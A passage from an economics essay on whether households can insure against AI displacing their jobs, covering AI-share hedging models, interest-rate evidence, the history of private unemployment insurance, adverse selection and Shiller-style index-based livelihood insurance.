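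If output rises, the state is in a better position than Arrow and Lind assumed. Ghesquiere and Mahul show that a public commitment has a negative cost of risk if taxpayers fund it mainly when national income is high. Insurance that pays displaced workers during a boom meets this condition, provided the tax falls on those who share in the boom.

### Whether anyone would honour the claim

No insurance policy can compensate for human extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or collect, though the chance of it may affect share prices today. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, starts from the judgment-proof problem, in which a party that cannot pay for the harm it causes has too little reason to be careful. He notes that governments could not pay for an existential catastrophe either. He proposes charging AI developers a fee before each large training run, based on expert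 estimates of the risk, and spending the money on safety research. This is insurance only in name, because it can make the disaster less likely but cannot pay the victims.

A less extreme transformation could still make a contract worthless. Gollier lists a stable legal environment among the actuaries' conditions, and the standard theory of risk-sharing assumes that everyone pays in full. A policy that promises a fixed number of dollars in 2040 could be worth very little if prices rise drastically, although a promised share of output would avoid this problem. The insurer may also fail. In *Optimal insurance with counterparty default risk*, Biffis and Millossovich (2011) let the chance of default depend on the premium, the promised payments and the insurer's assets, so a buyer cannot judge a policy by its promises alone.

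Doubt about whether owners will pay makes cover less valuable but doesn't necessarily destroy the market. Suppose both groups in the 70/30 economy expect the contract to be honored in only half the cases in which AI displaces workers. The premium then falls from 2.4 to 1.25. Households consume 103 if owners pay and 52.5 if they don't, and they gain about half as much from the contract as before.

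This calculation treats default as bad luck, but owners could choose to default. The original contract requires them to hand over 48.9 of their 97.5 just when they have become by far the richest group. They might persuade a legislature to cancel it, or move their assets to a country whose courts would not enforce it. A public promise can also be broken, because a later government can repeal it.

One safeguard is for owners to hand over shares in the AI companies when they sign the contract, so that households, or a fund acting for them, already hold the shares and nobody needs to extract the money later. Households would still depend on courts to recognise their title and on companies to pay their shareholders. Growiec and colleagues raise the possibility that transformative AI itself might come to administer the gains, in which case the shares could be worth no more than an insurance policy.

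## AI shares as partial insurance

Premise 4 is that existing assets and private insurers do not cover households against displacement. The asset that comes closest to doing so is a share in a company that would profit from AI. Anyone with a brokerage account can buy one. If AI enriches its owners while wages fall, the share should gain value when the household needs money, so it would act as a hedge. In the 70/30 economy, a household with enough AI shares would own roughly what the ideal contract provided, a claim on part of total output. If ordinary households could build up such a claim at a reasonable price, the case for public insurance would be much weaker.

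### What the hedge costs

Andrew Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, models this motive for buying AI shares in *Hedging the Singularity*. AI agents wrote most of the paper. Chen gave them a short outline and 25 automated tests, picked the best of five drafts and corrected a few errors by hand. In a preface he wrote himself, he describes the agents as good at formalising a theory and poor at judgement calls, and acknowledges that one of the three propositions is wrong as stated. The share prices below do not depend on that proposition, and they hold up when checked by hand.

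In this model, a typical household receives 70% of the economy's output, and the owners of private AI capital receive the rest. Each year there is a probability p of a sudden leap in AI that raises output by half and halves the household's share. The household's consumption then falls by 25%, from 70% to 52.5% of initial output. The household can buy AI shares, which pay 15% of all dividends before the leap and 32% after it, and other shares, which pay the remainder. It cannot buy founders' stakes or shares in unlisted companies.

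The price of a share, as a multiple of its yearly dividend, is

P/D = A / (1 − A)

where

A = β(1 + g)^(1−γ) × [(1 − p) + p(1 − ξ) × (φ(1 + η))^(−γ) × Γ]

A is the value today of next year's dividend, relative to this year's. The values of all later dividends add up to A + A² + A³ + …, which equals A/(1 − A). The first part of A covers ordinary growth. The household discounts the future by β = 0.96 a year, and dividends grow by g = 2%. The household also grows richer at that rate, so it values each extra unit of consumption less. With a risk aversion γ of 4, these effects multiply to 0.905.

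The bracketed term accounts for AI. With probability 1 − p nothing happens, and with probability p the leap occurs. ξ is the chance that the leap ends in human extinction, which makes dividends worthless. If people survive, the household consumes φ(1 + η) = 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 of what it did before, so an extra unit of consumption is worth 0.75^(−4), or 3.16 times as much to it. Γ is the factor by which a share's dividends grow when the leap occurs, which is 3.2 for AI shares and 1.2 for the others.

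Suppose p is 1% a year and there is no extinction risk. For other shares, A is 0.905 × (0.99 + 0.01 × 3.16 × 1.2) = 0.930, and the price is 13.3 times dividends. For AI shares the same formula gives about 76, which is far too high because it assumes that AI dividends could more than triple again at every later leap, although AI companies can never pay more than 100% of all dividends. Chen's exact calculation gives 26.5. We can check this against the market as a whole. Total dividends grow by half at every leap, so the formula works for all shares together and gives 15.25. Other shares make up 85% of dividends, so the figure for AI shares must be (15.25 − 0.85 × 13.26)/0.15 = 26.5.

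With no risk of a leap, both kinds would trade at about 9.5 times dividends. If one leap in five ended in extinction, the ratios would be 20.5 and 12.0. If the household could protect itself fully by buying every kind of AI capital, they would be about 9.1 and 8.8. Nearly all of the price gap therefore exists because the household can't buy the cover it wants.

The gap is more informative than the levels, because the levels don't match the market. With p at 1%, the same assumptions imply a safe interest rate of 10.4% after inflation, several times the actual rate, and actual shares trade at much higher multiples of their dividends than the assumptions imply. Chen notes that the technology-heavy NASDAQ index has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, but concedes that part of this reflects earnings growth, which is unrelated to hedging.

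The lower return on AI shares acts as an insurance premium. In a year without a leap, the household earns about 5.8% on AI shares and 9.7% on other shares. Moving $100,000 into AI shares therefore costs about $3,800 a year and brings in about $120,000 more if the leap comes. If the chance of a leap is 1% a year, the fair premium is $1,200. The ideal contract in the 70/30 economy cost less than half its fair premium because the future rich sold it. Here the owners of private AI capital do not sell, and households pay about three times the fair premium.

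AI shares do not make households as a group safer. Chen assumes that their consumption falls by 25% when the leap comes, whatever they hold, and the price of AI shares rises until nobody wants to buy more. A single household can protect itself by outbidding others for the shares, but households can protect themselves as a group only if the owners of AI give something up.

### Competitors that do not exist yet

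One reason owners don't sell, even though the ideal contract benefits them as well, is that many of them have not yet become owners. This idea comes from *The Demographics of Innovation and Asset Returns* (Garleanu, Kogan and Panageas, 2008), an early draft of their *Displacement risk and asset returns* (2012). In their model, inventors arrive each year with new products that raise total output but take customers from established firms and make older workers' skills less valuable. Established firms get some of the value of the new products, and newcomers keep the rest.

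People alive in this model can trade a contingent claim on every shock, as Arrow and Debreu imagined, but this does them little good. The people who will gain most from the next wave of invention have not yet entered the economy, so they cannot sign a contract, and everyone who can sign wants the same side of it. Leonid Kogan illustrates the result in HuffPost's *Innovation Poses Risks for Older Workers and Firms* with households that consume $100,000 a year today. Ten years later, they consume $120,000 and new households consume $200,000, with four original households for every new one. Average consumption has risen by 36%, but the original households' consumption has risen by only 20%.

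A broad portfolio of shares makes the problem worse in this model, because a burst of invention lowers both the value of established firms and their workers' pay. Growth firms, which are likely to produce some of the new inventions themselves, lose less value, so investors accept lower average returns on them.

Gârleanu, Panageas and colleagues (2015), in *Drifting apart*, measured how much shareholders lose to new companies. From about 1960 to 2012, dividends per share of the S&P 500 grew roughly 2 percentage points a year more slowly than all dividends in the economy. Most of the difference arose because new companies joined the index, and an investor who tracked it had to sell part of her old holdings to buy them. Over thirty years, such a gap leaves her with little more than half of what she would have received had her dividends kept pace. The firms that held up best against newcomers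 also earned about 3.5 points a year less than those that held up worst. This difference in earnings is close to the $3,800 on $100,000 in Chen's model, though it comes from ordinary turnover among companies, not AI.

A translator who foresaw in 2014 what language models would do to her trade could not have bought shares in OpenAI or Anthropic, which were founded in 2015 and 2021. She could have bought shares in Nvidia, which makes chips that both companies use, if she had guessed that chips would be the bottleneck.

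Gârleanu and Panageas (2025) argue in *Finance in a Time of Disruptive Growth* that investing in start-ups does not solve this. A very few new firms capture most of the gains, and any one private-equity fund, which invests in unlisted companies, holds only some of the candidates, so an investor may buy a stake in fifty start-ups and miss the one that displaces her employer. Founders also have to keep a large stake, because outside investors would otherwise worry that they might stop working hard. Gârleanu and Panageas suggest that land, buildings and commodities are better hedges because every firm needs them. Korinek and Stiglitz reached a similar conclusion about land. But the property a displaced worker is most likely to own is her home, and its price depends on local jobs.

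### Who owns shares, and what a listing changes

Suppose a household spends $50,000 a year and wants AI shares to replace the 25%, or $12,500, that it would lose in Chen's model. Each dollar of AI dividends becomes $3.20 after the leap, a gain of $2.20, so the household needs shares that pay about $5,700 a year today. At 26.5 times dividends, those shares cost about $150,000.

Few households have that much. The Federal Reserve's 2022 survey of family finances found that 58% of American families owned shares, including those in retirement accounts, and that the median holding among owners was about $52,000, spread over companies of every kind. Growiec and colleagues cite a Gini coefficient of more than 0.9 for US share ownership, which is about what it would be if a tenth of people owned all the shares in equal amounts. The workers with the clearest losses so far, 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed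 occupations, have had the least time to save. A public fund could hold shares for people who own none, but that would be public cover, and premise 4 concerns what households can arrange for themselves.

Stock market listings let the public buy shares in more AI companies. The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call* describes OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which also develops AI, as the largest privately held companies in history, all about to go public. In November 2026 Anthropic amended its S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before offering shares to the public. The missing assets in Chen's model are private stakes like these, so listing them should shrink the gap in insurance.

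How much insurance a stock market listing provides depends partly on how many shares are sold and at what price. A company normally sells only a small part of itself when it lists, and founders, staff and early investors keep most of the rest, at least for a time. The share price also already reflects the profits investors expect. A worker who buys at that price is insured in the sense that she gains if AI turns out to be more profitable than expected, but she does not share in the earlier rise in value. She also gets no stake in firms that have not been founded yet. Listings do help people in countries without an AI industry, who can buy foreign shares more easily than their governments can tax foreign profits.

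### Shares that fall when jobs do

Basis risk was easy to see in the autumn of 2026. An index of chip makers' shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). Employers also cut jobs in November. A graduate who had put her savings into chip makers as a precaution, and who could not find a first programming job that month, would have lost a quarter of her savings while out of work.

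A fall in the price of AI shares does not by itself make them a bad hedge. If investors had concluded that AI would displace fewer workers than they had thought, the cover would have become less valuable because people needed it less. But the reasons Reuters gave in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) were mostly different. Investors questioned how companies would finance their AI spending and whether it would earn a return, and they worried that the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction. AI can replace workers even when the company that built it is losing money. If several companies sell similar models and undercut one another, their customers get most of the gains.

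Other events could push shares and jobs down together. In February 2026 an essay by Citrini that imagined mass layoffs of office workers spread widely online and caused share prices to fall, according to Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). If that account is right, a broad portfolio lost value because of fears about the same layoffs it would have to insure against. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank in Washington, warns that the fragile financing behind AI investment could deepen any downturn in that investment. Workers would then lose jobs because AI had disappointed, and AI shares would be especially poor insurance because they would be falling at the same time.

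### What interest rates suggest about the odds

The value of any hedge depends on how likely investors think the event is, and share prices are a poor guide because so many things move them. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, propose looking at long-term real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. A standard approximation is

r ≈ ρ + γg + d

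where ρ is impatience, γ is risk aversion as before, g is expected growth in consumption and d is the yearly chance of extinction. People who expect to be much richer have little reason to save, and people who expect to be dead have none, so borrowers must offer more to attract their money. With ρ at 1% and γ at 1, growth of 2% implies a rate of 3%, and growth of 30%, the threshold that Chow and colleagues use for transformative AI, implies 31%. They find in inflation-linked bonds, and in forecasts covering 89 countries, that higher expected growth does go with higher long-term rates.

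Actual rates are far below 31%. In *AGI and the EMH* (2023), the same economists concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or markets were badly wrong. Halperin told the Mercatus Center in March 2026 that the thirty-year real rate was 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but within the historical range, and that expectations of 5% growth would be hard to detect. The jump in Chen's model would be even harder to detect, because a 1% yearly chance of a 50% jump adds only half a percentage point to average growth. Low rates are therefore evidence against an imminent explosion in output, but they are compatible with a risk well worth insuring.

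Low interest rates may even be a symptom of the risk that AI displaces people. The growth that matters for rates is growth in the consumption of people who buy bonds. If those people expect AI to displace them, they want to save more, and rates fall. In Chen's model, raising the yearly chance of a leap from zero to 1% lowers the safe rate from 12.8% to 10.4%. In a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the safe rate falls to near zero while growth rises from 2% to 11%. But in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), Maresca had predicted that rates would rise as households compete to build up wealth before AI arrives, so theory alone does not settle whether rates rise or fall.

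*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) tracks US government bond yields around 30 release dates of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. After 17 of the releases, forecasters on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, expected general AI sooner. Yields fell clearly around those 17 releases and did not move significantly around the other 13. The direction of the result holds when any three releases are dropped, although it loses statistical significance for some combinations.

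PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?* calculates that a forward-looking real interest rate has risen by about one percentage point since January 2023, but that it fell by about one point in total on 43 days when companies released new models. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren 2025) also examines releases of models that anyone may download and modify. Yields moved in the opposite direction around those releases, so the combined effect of AI news may be small.

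Nobody has shown why yields fall. If everyone shared risks perfectly, the falls would mean that each release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or 1.5 points over all 30 releases. It is hard to believe that investors became so pessimistic about growth. Yields may instead fall because the wealthy save more of their gains from AI and so bid up bonds, or because bond buyers fear displacement. Andrews and Farboodi cannot distinguish between these two explanations. The price of insurance against a US government default barely moved, so they find little support for the theory that AI lowers yields by making default less likely.

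One of their side results bears on premise 4. Neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia rose consistently around the releases, not even around those that led forecasters to expect general AI sooner. A good hedge should gain value when the danger grows. Nvidia's share price is volatile and thirty releases are a small sample, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect, but it gives no evidence that these shares would protect a household.

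### Blocking AI, or taxing its owners

If households cannot buy enough cover, they may prefer that AI not advance. In an extension of Chen's model, the leap raises total output from 100 to 150 and can also go well for households, who start with 70% of output. They have a 70% chance of ending up with all of it, which would raise their consumption from 70 to 150, and otherwise their consumption falls to 52.5. Although their consumption would rise by more than 70% on average, they choose to give up 1% of it permanently to stop AI. If they could buy all the private AI capital, they would consume 105 in both cases and would let AI proceed.

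The result holds only if households are very cautious, because they are giving up a large average gain to avoid a loss of a quarter. Chen raises their risk aversion from 4 to 10 for this example. At 4 they accept the gamble, and working through the example at other values shows that they start refusing it at about 9. Economists use 10 when they try to explain the high returns on shares, as Gârleanu and colleagues do, but Andrews and Farboodi use 2.

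The faulty proposition states that sufficiently cautious households block AI when they cannot hedge, and never do so when they can, provided that blocking costs little. The preface to *Hedging the Singularity* says this is incorrect because the model includes extinction, and that it holds without extinction. At this level of risk aversion, zero consumption is infinitely bad, so any chance of extinction would make even a fully hedged household block AI. The extension avoids this by giving extinction a well-being of zero, but every living person's well-being is negative on this scale, so extinction becomes the best outcome.

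A government could instead promise compensation. Suppose that it taxes owners' consumption after the leap at a rate τ and gives the money to households, and that a fraction δτ of the money goes to waste. Leaving out ordinary growth, households then consume

φα(1 + η) + τ(1 − δτ)(1 − φα)(1 + η)

where α is their original share of output. The first term is what they have left after displacement, and the second is the transfer. Chen sets δ at 0.5, so a tax of 20% wastes a tenth of what it raises. He concludes that transfers do little in ordinary conditions and become powerful when output explodes, because abundance swamps the waste.

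His equation supports a stronger conclusion. Let x be the amount households have lost as a fraction of what owners have after the leap. When δ is 0.5, the tax that returns households exactly to their old consumption is

τ = 1 − √(1 − 2x)

In the main case x is 17.5/97.5, or 0.18, and the tax is 20%. The table applies the formula to that case, to Chen's case of tenfold growth, and to two harsher cases. Before the leap, output is 100 and households consume 70 of it.

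| Case | Output after | Households, no transfer | Owners, no transfer | Tax that restores households |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen's main case | 150 | 52.5 | 97.5 | 20% |
| Chen's tenfold growth | 1,000 | 35 | 965 | 4% |
| Smaller gain in output | 120 | 42 | 78 | 47% |
| Near-total displacement | 150 | 5.3 | 144.7 | 68% |

Transfers therefore do not need explosive growth. Even if δ were 0.9, the tax in the main case would be only about 23%. Explosive growth lowers the tax needed, but whether full compensation is possible depends on x, the ratio of households' losses to owners' resources. No tax is enough once x passes one half, as happens when output barely rises and households lose most of what they had. The equation leaves out any effect of the tax on how much owners invest in AI, so actual tax rates would probably have to be higher.

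A promise of this kind would change share prices before any leap occurred. If households trusted the government to restore their consumption, they would need a hedge much less. Under the assumptions that put AI shares at 26.5 times dividends, the ratio would drop to about 12. Current holders of AI shares would lose more than half their investment as soon as the promise became credible, so they would have good reason to oppose it.

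## Why private insurers do not cover lost earnings

Shares track a household's losses only roughly, so premise 4 also depends on whether insurers would sell policies that cover lost earnings directly. Insurers have tried to sell such policies for more than a century, and the results help distinguish legal obstacles from economic ones.

### Attempts to sell the cover

Unions and employers were among the first to offer protection against job loss. Before Britain introduced public unemployment insurance in 1911, nearly all its trade unions had some plan for unemployed members, according to the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours private alternatives to the public system. In the United States, 38 firms set up plans between 1917 and 1933. At the machinery maker J.I. Case, employees paid in 5% of their earnings and the company matched them until the account held a year's pay, which is closer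 to saving than to insurance. American unions started plans during depressions, but many dropped them when work picked up.

New York banned commercial insurers from selling unemployment insurance and stopped those operating there from selling banned types of cover in other states, as the legal scholar Michael Rappaport explains in *Private Unemployment Insurance*. The state's legislature rejected bills to allow unemployment insurance in 1919 and 1924. The first failed after the state's insurance regulator warned that an untried product would endanger policyholders' money, and the second partly because the labour leader Samuel Gompers feared that it would strengthen unions run by employers. In 1926 Haley Fiske, president of Metropolitan Life, one of the largest insurers, promised that "we are going to issue unemployment insurance". A third bill passed in 1931, but Governor Franklin Roosevelt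 vetoed it, partly to protect his plans for a public scheme.

Rappaport blames government for the lack of private cover for lost earnings, though he admits that nobody knows whether such cover would have succeeded. The best evidence that it could have is that two Michigan insurers sold it at a profit from 1910. State law let them insure only railway conductors, so they may not have done as well in other trades.

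The more recent failures had causes other than legal bans. PayCheck Guardian began selling job-loss policies in 2008 and stopped in 2009, after industry consultants warned that customers knew their own situations better than the insurer did. In 2011 an insurance executive and a mathematician from the University of Pennsylvania were planning another attempt. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Creating a private market for unemployment insurance* (2011) quoted a woman who had already been laid off and said she would "grab it in a heartbeat".

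Private insurers mostly sell job-loss cover together with something else. Indian insurers offer it as an add-on, according to the news site Patrika (2026). In Russia it mainly suits people with loans, the economist Nina Gukasova says in Агентство «Москва»'s *Страховка от увольнения может стать новой нормой в эпоху ИИ*. She expects it to spread first as a benefit from employers. Bundling helps an insurer because people who get cover through a loan or a company's plan did not seek it out in the expectation of being fired.

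### What workers know about their own jobs

Adverse selection is the best-documented reason why the market failed. Hendren (2017), in *Knowledge of Future Job Loss and Implications for Unemployment Insurance*, used a US survey that asked workers over 50 to estimate their chance of losing their job within twelve months. He compared 26,640 answers, from 1992 to 2013, with whether the workers then lost their jobs. About 3.1% of the workers lost their jobs involuntarily, compared with 1.9% of those who had put the chance at zero. Each extra ten percentage points in a worker's forecast went with a rise of about 0.8 percentage points in the actual rate, even among workers of similar age, pay, occupation, industry and time in the job, so an insurer who knew all those facts would still know less about the risk than the worker.

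Households act on this knowledge. When workers put their chance of losing their job above 50%, their spouses were about two percentage points more likely to start work, from a usual rate of 3.9%. In a second survey, which covered workers of all ages, families spent 2.7% less on food in the year before a job loss, although their income had not yet fallen. People who prepare in this way would presumably also buy insurance when they saw trouble coming.

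A simple example shows how that destroys a market. Suppose 90 workers each have a 1% chance of losing their job and ten have a 22% chance, so the average is 3.1%, as in the survey. Each can buy a policy that pays $10,000 if they lose their job. If everybody buys, claims average $310 each, but a fair price for the 90 lower-risk workers is $100. Unless they will pay $310, they leave, and the insurer has to charge the other ten $2,200. If those ten also differ in risk, the safest of them leave next.

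Hendren generalises this. Let p be a worker's chance of job loss and m the average chance among everyone whose risk is at least p. A worker will join the pool only if a dollar after job loss is worth at least this many times as much to her as a dollar while employed:

T(p) = [m / (1 − m)] × [(1 − p) / p]

For the ninety workers, T is about 3.2. If nobody values the dollar at more than their own T, no policy can make a profit at any price.

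Hendren estimated what workers would pay for insurance by looking at how much their spending falls. Food spending drops by about 7% when people become unemployed, or 9% after correcting for cuts they had already made. With a risk aversion of 2, the 9% drop implies that they would pay about 20% more than a fair price. Those earlier cuts and spouses' decisions to work both imply a figure closer to 60%.

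Insurers would need much more. The forecasts predict job loss well enough that the average mark-up, T − 1, must be at least 77%. This estimate assumes only that workers' true beliefs are right on average and that their answers contain no information beyond those beliefs. But an insurer could target the group with the lowest T, so a high average does not rule out a market. With further assumptions about how people misreport their beliefs, Hendren's best estimate of the lowest mark-up is 336%. Those assumptions could be badly wrong and still leave it above 60%.

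The usual remedies do not close the gap. A six-month waiting period lowers the minimum average mark-up only to 58%. Selling only to people with more than five years in their job raises it to 110%, because when most customers are safe, the few who know they are in danger raise costs by a larger proportion of the fair price. IncomeAssure sold cover on top of public unemployment benefits, at prices that Hendren roughly estimates were more than 500% above fair ones. Critics complained that the company did not make clear how much of the promised income the government was already paying.

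A private market could work if workers overestimated their risk of job loss enough. Hendren calculates that they would have to think job loss 5.7 times as likely as it is, but the correct figure is about 2.5. He divides the required ratio, 4.3, by the mark-up alone, 0.75, when his own condition calls for the full valuation, 1.75. Workers' average forecast was 15.7%, five times the actual rate. Hendren attributes much of this gap to survey error, since mistaken answers about a tiny chance are usually too high. If workers did believe their forecasts, some might have bought insurance at the price insurers needed to charge, but it would have been a bad deal for them.

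The forecasts come from older workers and predate generative AI. Workers under 50 also cut their food spending before losing a job, so they probably anticipate the loss as older workers do. It is uncertain whether workers would also anticipate layoffs caused by AI, because an employer may automate a department without warning its staff.

### Careless workers and bad years

Moral hazard alone cannot explain the missing market. A policy that pays $100 hardly changes how hard anyone works or looks for a job, so a small amount of cover benefits people with almost no waste from reduced effort. That waste grows roughly with the square of the cover. Moral hazard therefore limits how much insurance people should have, but it can eliminate the market only if insurers also have fixed costs that premiums on small policies cannot meet.

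Policies on one person's job are still easy to abuse. In Hendren's sample of older workers, 5.3% retired each year, a larger share than lost their jobs. If employers agreed to report retirements as layoffs and the insurer could not tell the difference, it would pay many people for leaving jobs they had already planned to leave.

Correlated claims are a minor problem in ordinary times. Hendren finds that the year explains only 0.19% of the variation in who loses a job, and concludes that insurers could exclude the effect of national unemployment and cover the remaining 99.81%. The 0.19% figure makes the shared risk look somewhat smaller than it is, because nearly all the variation in a rare event comes from which people it strikes. In the pooling formula, the correlation ρ between two workers' losses is 0.0019, which implies that claims in a very large pool typically run about a quarter above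 or below average from year to year. Insurers can hold reserves against swings of that size.

AI could make the correlation between workers' job losses far higher. Suppose an occupation has a 90% chance of an ordinary year, in which 3% of workers lose their jobs, and a 10% chance of a year in which half do. The correlation is then about 0.28, roughly 150 times Hendren's figure. An insurer that covered 10,000 of these workers for $25,000 each would collect $19 million in fair premiums and owe $125 million in the bad year. Excluding such years from the policy, as Hendren suggests for national downturns, would remove the cover that workers worried about AI want most.

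Employers often know as much about coming layoffs as their workers do, which might make them better placed than insurance companies to insure their staff. Hendren suggests several reasons why they still offer little severance pay. It may reduce effort or attract the wrong applicants, and a firm may be unwilling to bear a risk that affects much of its staff at once. The last reason is weaker when a firm profits from replacing workers with AI, because it can then afford to pay them, but it is just as strong when a competitor adopts AI first and takes the firm's customers.

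### Losses that nobody can describe in advance

An insurance contract must specify what triggers payment, and Korinek and Stiglitz observe that this is hard to do for a technology that does not exist yet. A 2012 policy against "replacement by industrial robots" would have paid a translator nothing when language models replaced her. They conclude that a worker would need cover against any technology that lowers wages. The broadest such policy would cover any fall in pay, whatever the cause. The insurer would not have to describe the technology, but it would again be exposed to adverse selection and moral hazard.

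In May 2025 the start-up Singularity announced SingularityShield, which it called the first income protection for people who lose their jobs to AI (Singularity, 2025). The policy deals with the problem by using two triggers, according to Artemis' *Artificial intelligence taken your job?*. The company's own index of displacement, built from corporate filings, official statistics and market data, must pass a threshold, and the policyholder must receive a layoff notice. The policy then pays up to half of take-home pay for three, six or twelve months.

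The design shares some problems with each kind of insurance. A worker who suspects her employer is about to cut staff still has more reason to buy a policy, and the index tends to make policies payable at the same time. The company said it would find partner insurers and reinsurers to carry these risks rather than carry them itself.

Even if it found them, the cover would be small compared with the loss in premise 4. Someone who takes home $50,000 could receive at most $25,000. If displacement cut her pay by a quarter for twenty years, she would lose $250,000. The policy also would not pay a graduate who cannot find a job, or a worker who keeps her job at lower pay. Yet slower hiring is the main cause of the gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found among young workers, and the Apollo study found lower wage growth without job losses.

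Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers are among the insurers pulling back from covering AI liability, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, and Berkley has excluded AI altogether from some of its policies for company directors and professionals. Their caution suggests how insurers behave when they have no record of past losses to base a price on.

### Buying cover after the news

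Timing would be a problem even for an insurer that could observe everything and describe every technology. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, imagines identical people who each expect to have 200 units of corn next year if conditions are good and 80 if they are bad. A person who secretly learns that the year will be good can sell her claims to corn in a bad year, which she knows are worthless, and raise her own consumption from 200 to 333. If everyone hears the same news, nobody will buy those claims. Prices change at once and each person eats what she would have eaten anyway, so the news has no value to the community.

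The news also harms nobody in that example, because people with identical prospects have no risk they can share with one another. Households and AI owners have different prospects, so news that arrives before they trade removes part of the risk they could have shared. Economists call this loss the Hirshleifer effect.

Suppose that the chance of displacement in the 70/30 economy is 10% today. Next year's AI models have a one in five chance of raising it to 50%. Otherwise, they will show that displacement will not happen. If households trade only after the models come out and the news is bad, they give up 14 in the ordinary state and consume 84 after displacement, compared with 2.4 and 101.4 if they trade today. The table gives the steady consumption that each group would today find just as good as its gamble.

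| When the groups trade | Households | Owners |
|---|---|---|
| Before the news | 69.9 | 33.5 |
| After news that raises the chance to 50% or lowers it to zero | 69.4 | 32.8 |
| After news that settles the question, so that no trade happens | 67.7 | 32.2 |

Households and owners would both rather sign before the partial news arrives, because waiting for it reduces households' gain from insurance by about a quarter and owners' gain by about half.

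This example leaves out the benefits of early news. Hirshleifer shows that public information benefits a community when people can change what they produce. A student who learns that AI will soon do most translation can train as a nurse instead. To have both insurance and the chance to adapt, people have to buy the insurance before they receive the forecast.

Korinek and Stiglitz argue that cover would have had to go on sale before AI became likely, which is the same problem over generations. They suggest that workers' "far-sighted ancestors" might have had to sign the contract for them. They add that cover might not have been cheap even then, because insurers can charge a lot for very large losses that are very unlikely. The price depends on the seller, since owners of AI in the 70/30 economy charge less than half the fair premium, whereas an ordinary insurer would have to hold reserves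 for a disaster that might never come.

The same problem arises with a single job. Hendren finds that workers have some slight knowledge of future unemployment up to ten years ahead, and suggests they may want insurance against learning that their job is at risk, as well as against losing it.

### Which obstacles apply to AI displacement

Adverse selection by workers and moral hazard matter most when a policy depends on one person's job. A translator may know that her agency is testing a new system, but she has no special knowledge of what AI will do to translators' pay. Korinek and Stiglitz see no reason why workers would understand the progress of AI better than insurers. The translator also cannot lower her occupation's average pay by working less hard. A contract tied to an index of that pay would avoid most of the problems that ruined PayCheck Guardian, though it would bring basis risk,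 because payouts might not match a worker's own losses.

Adverse selection and moral hazard could also arise on the seller's side if AI developers sold the cover. Korinek and Stiglitz expect the people who gain from AI to know more about it than the people who lose. A developer that knew its next model would disappoint would readily sell displacement cover, while one that expected a breakthrough would sell less or charge more, so cover would be cheapest when workers needed it least. Developers can also influence whether the insured event happens. Korinek and Stiglitz doubt that the highest earners' effort is very sensitive to such incentives, and suggest that Bill Gates would have worked much the same had he known in advance that the government would take half of his returns above $10 billion.

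When AI affects a whole occupation, insurers still face correlated claims, losses that are hard to describe and the problem of timing. Claims are more correlated than in ordinary layoffs, and an insurer can manage this only by passing the risk to people who gain when AI advances. Timing is the hardest problem to fix, because AI companies announce their progress publicly and each announcement changes the price of cover for everyone who has not yet bought it.

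## Markets in economic indexes and whether one could cover AI disruption

The Yale economist Robert Shiller has argued since the early 1990s that financial exchanges could offer protection that insurance companies do not. A contract that pays according to an average, such as the pay of all translators, avoids most adverse selection and moral hazard. Shiller (1993), in *The Theory of Index-Based Futures and Options Markets*, observed that no market let people hedge the price of labour, although most of their income depends on it. He proposed macro markets, where investors would trade claims on indexes such as national income or an occupation's pay, and livelihood insurance, which would pay when average income in the holder's line of work falls. Insurers could pass the risk of these policies on to investors in the macro markets.

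### Insuring the average

*Toward Livelihood Insurance*, a law article prompted by the Covid pandemic, gives a simple example in which restaurant workers earn an average of $25,000 in 2023. A security sold in 2024 pays a dollar for every dollar by which their average income in 2025 falls more than 10% below that level. If the average drops to $20,000, each security pays $2,500. A waiter who gets a pay rise collects the same amount per security as one who loses his job, so holding it gives neither a reason to work less, and the seller need not assess buyers or investigate claims.

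This simplicity creates basis risk. Suppose the average fell to $20,000 because one worker in five lost everything and the rest lost nothing. The worker who lost everything would get $2,500 towards a loss of $25,000, while the other four would collect $10,000 between them. The security works far better when everybody's pay falls by a similar amount. The clearest loss from AI so far, slower hiring of young people in exposed occupations, looks more like the concentrated losses in the example.

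Shiller's own design, in his 2003 book *The New Financial Order*, would reduce the mismatch by making part of the payment depend on the holder's income and on whether she keeps working or retrains. *Toward Livelihood Insurance* objects that this brings back the problems the index was meant to remove, because an insurer would again have to judge each buyer's prospects and the least successful people in a field would be the most eager to buy. Shiller conceded that large policies might have to depend on the index alone.

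The index also has to count everyone who started in an occupation, including those who left, as Shiller proposes. Suppose ten translators earn $50,000 each. Six leave for jobs that pay $30,000, and the four best stay and earn $60,000. The average pay of working translators has risen by 20%, but the average for the original ten has fallen by 16%, to $42,000. Shiller's index would still leave out a graduate who never got a first job as a translator. The law article suggests that a tax authority could publish the figures for this index cheaply if people entered their occupation on their tax returns.

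Length is a harder problem. A one-year policy covers only the fall that happens within the year, and the next policy starts from the lower average. A translator whose skills became worthless would collect once and lose income for decades. Shiller proposed a perpetual claim on an index of pay, whose holder receives changes in its price and a regular payment linked to the index, much as a shareholder receives capital gains and dividends. If yearly pay is w, investors require a return r and they expect pay to grow at a rate g, the claim is worth about

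w / (r − g)

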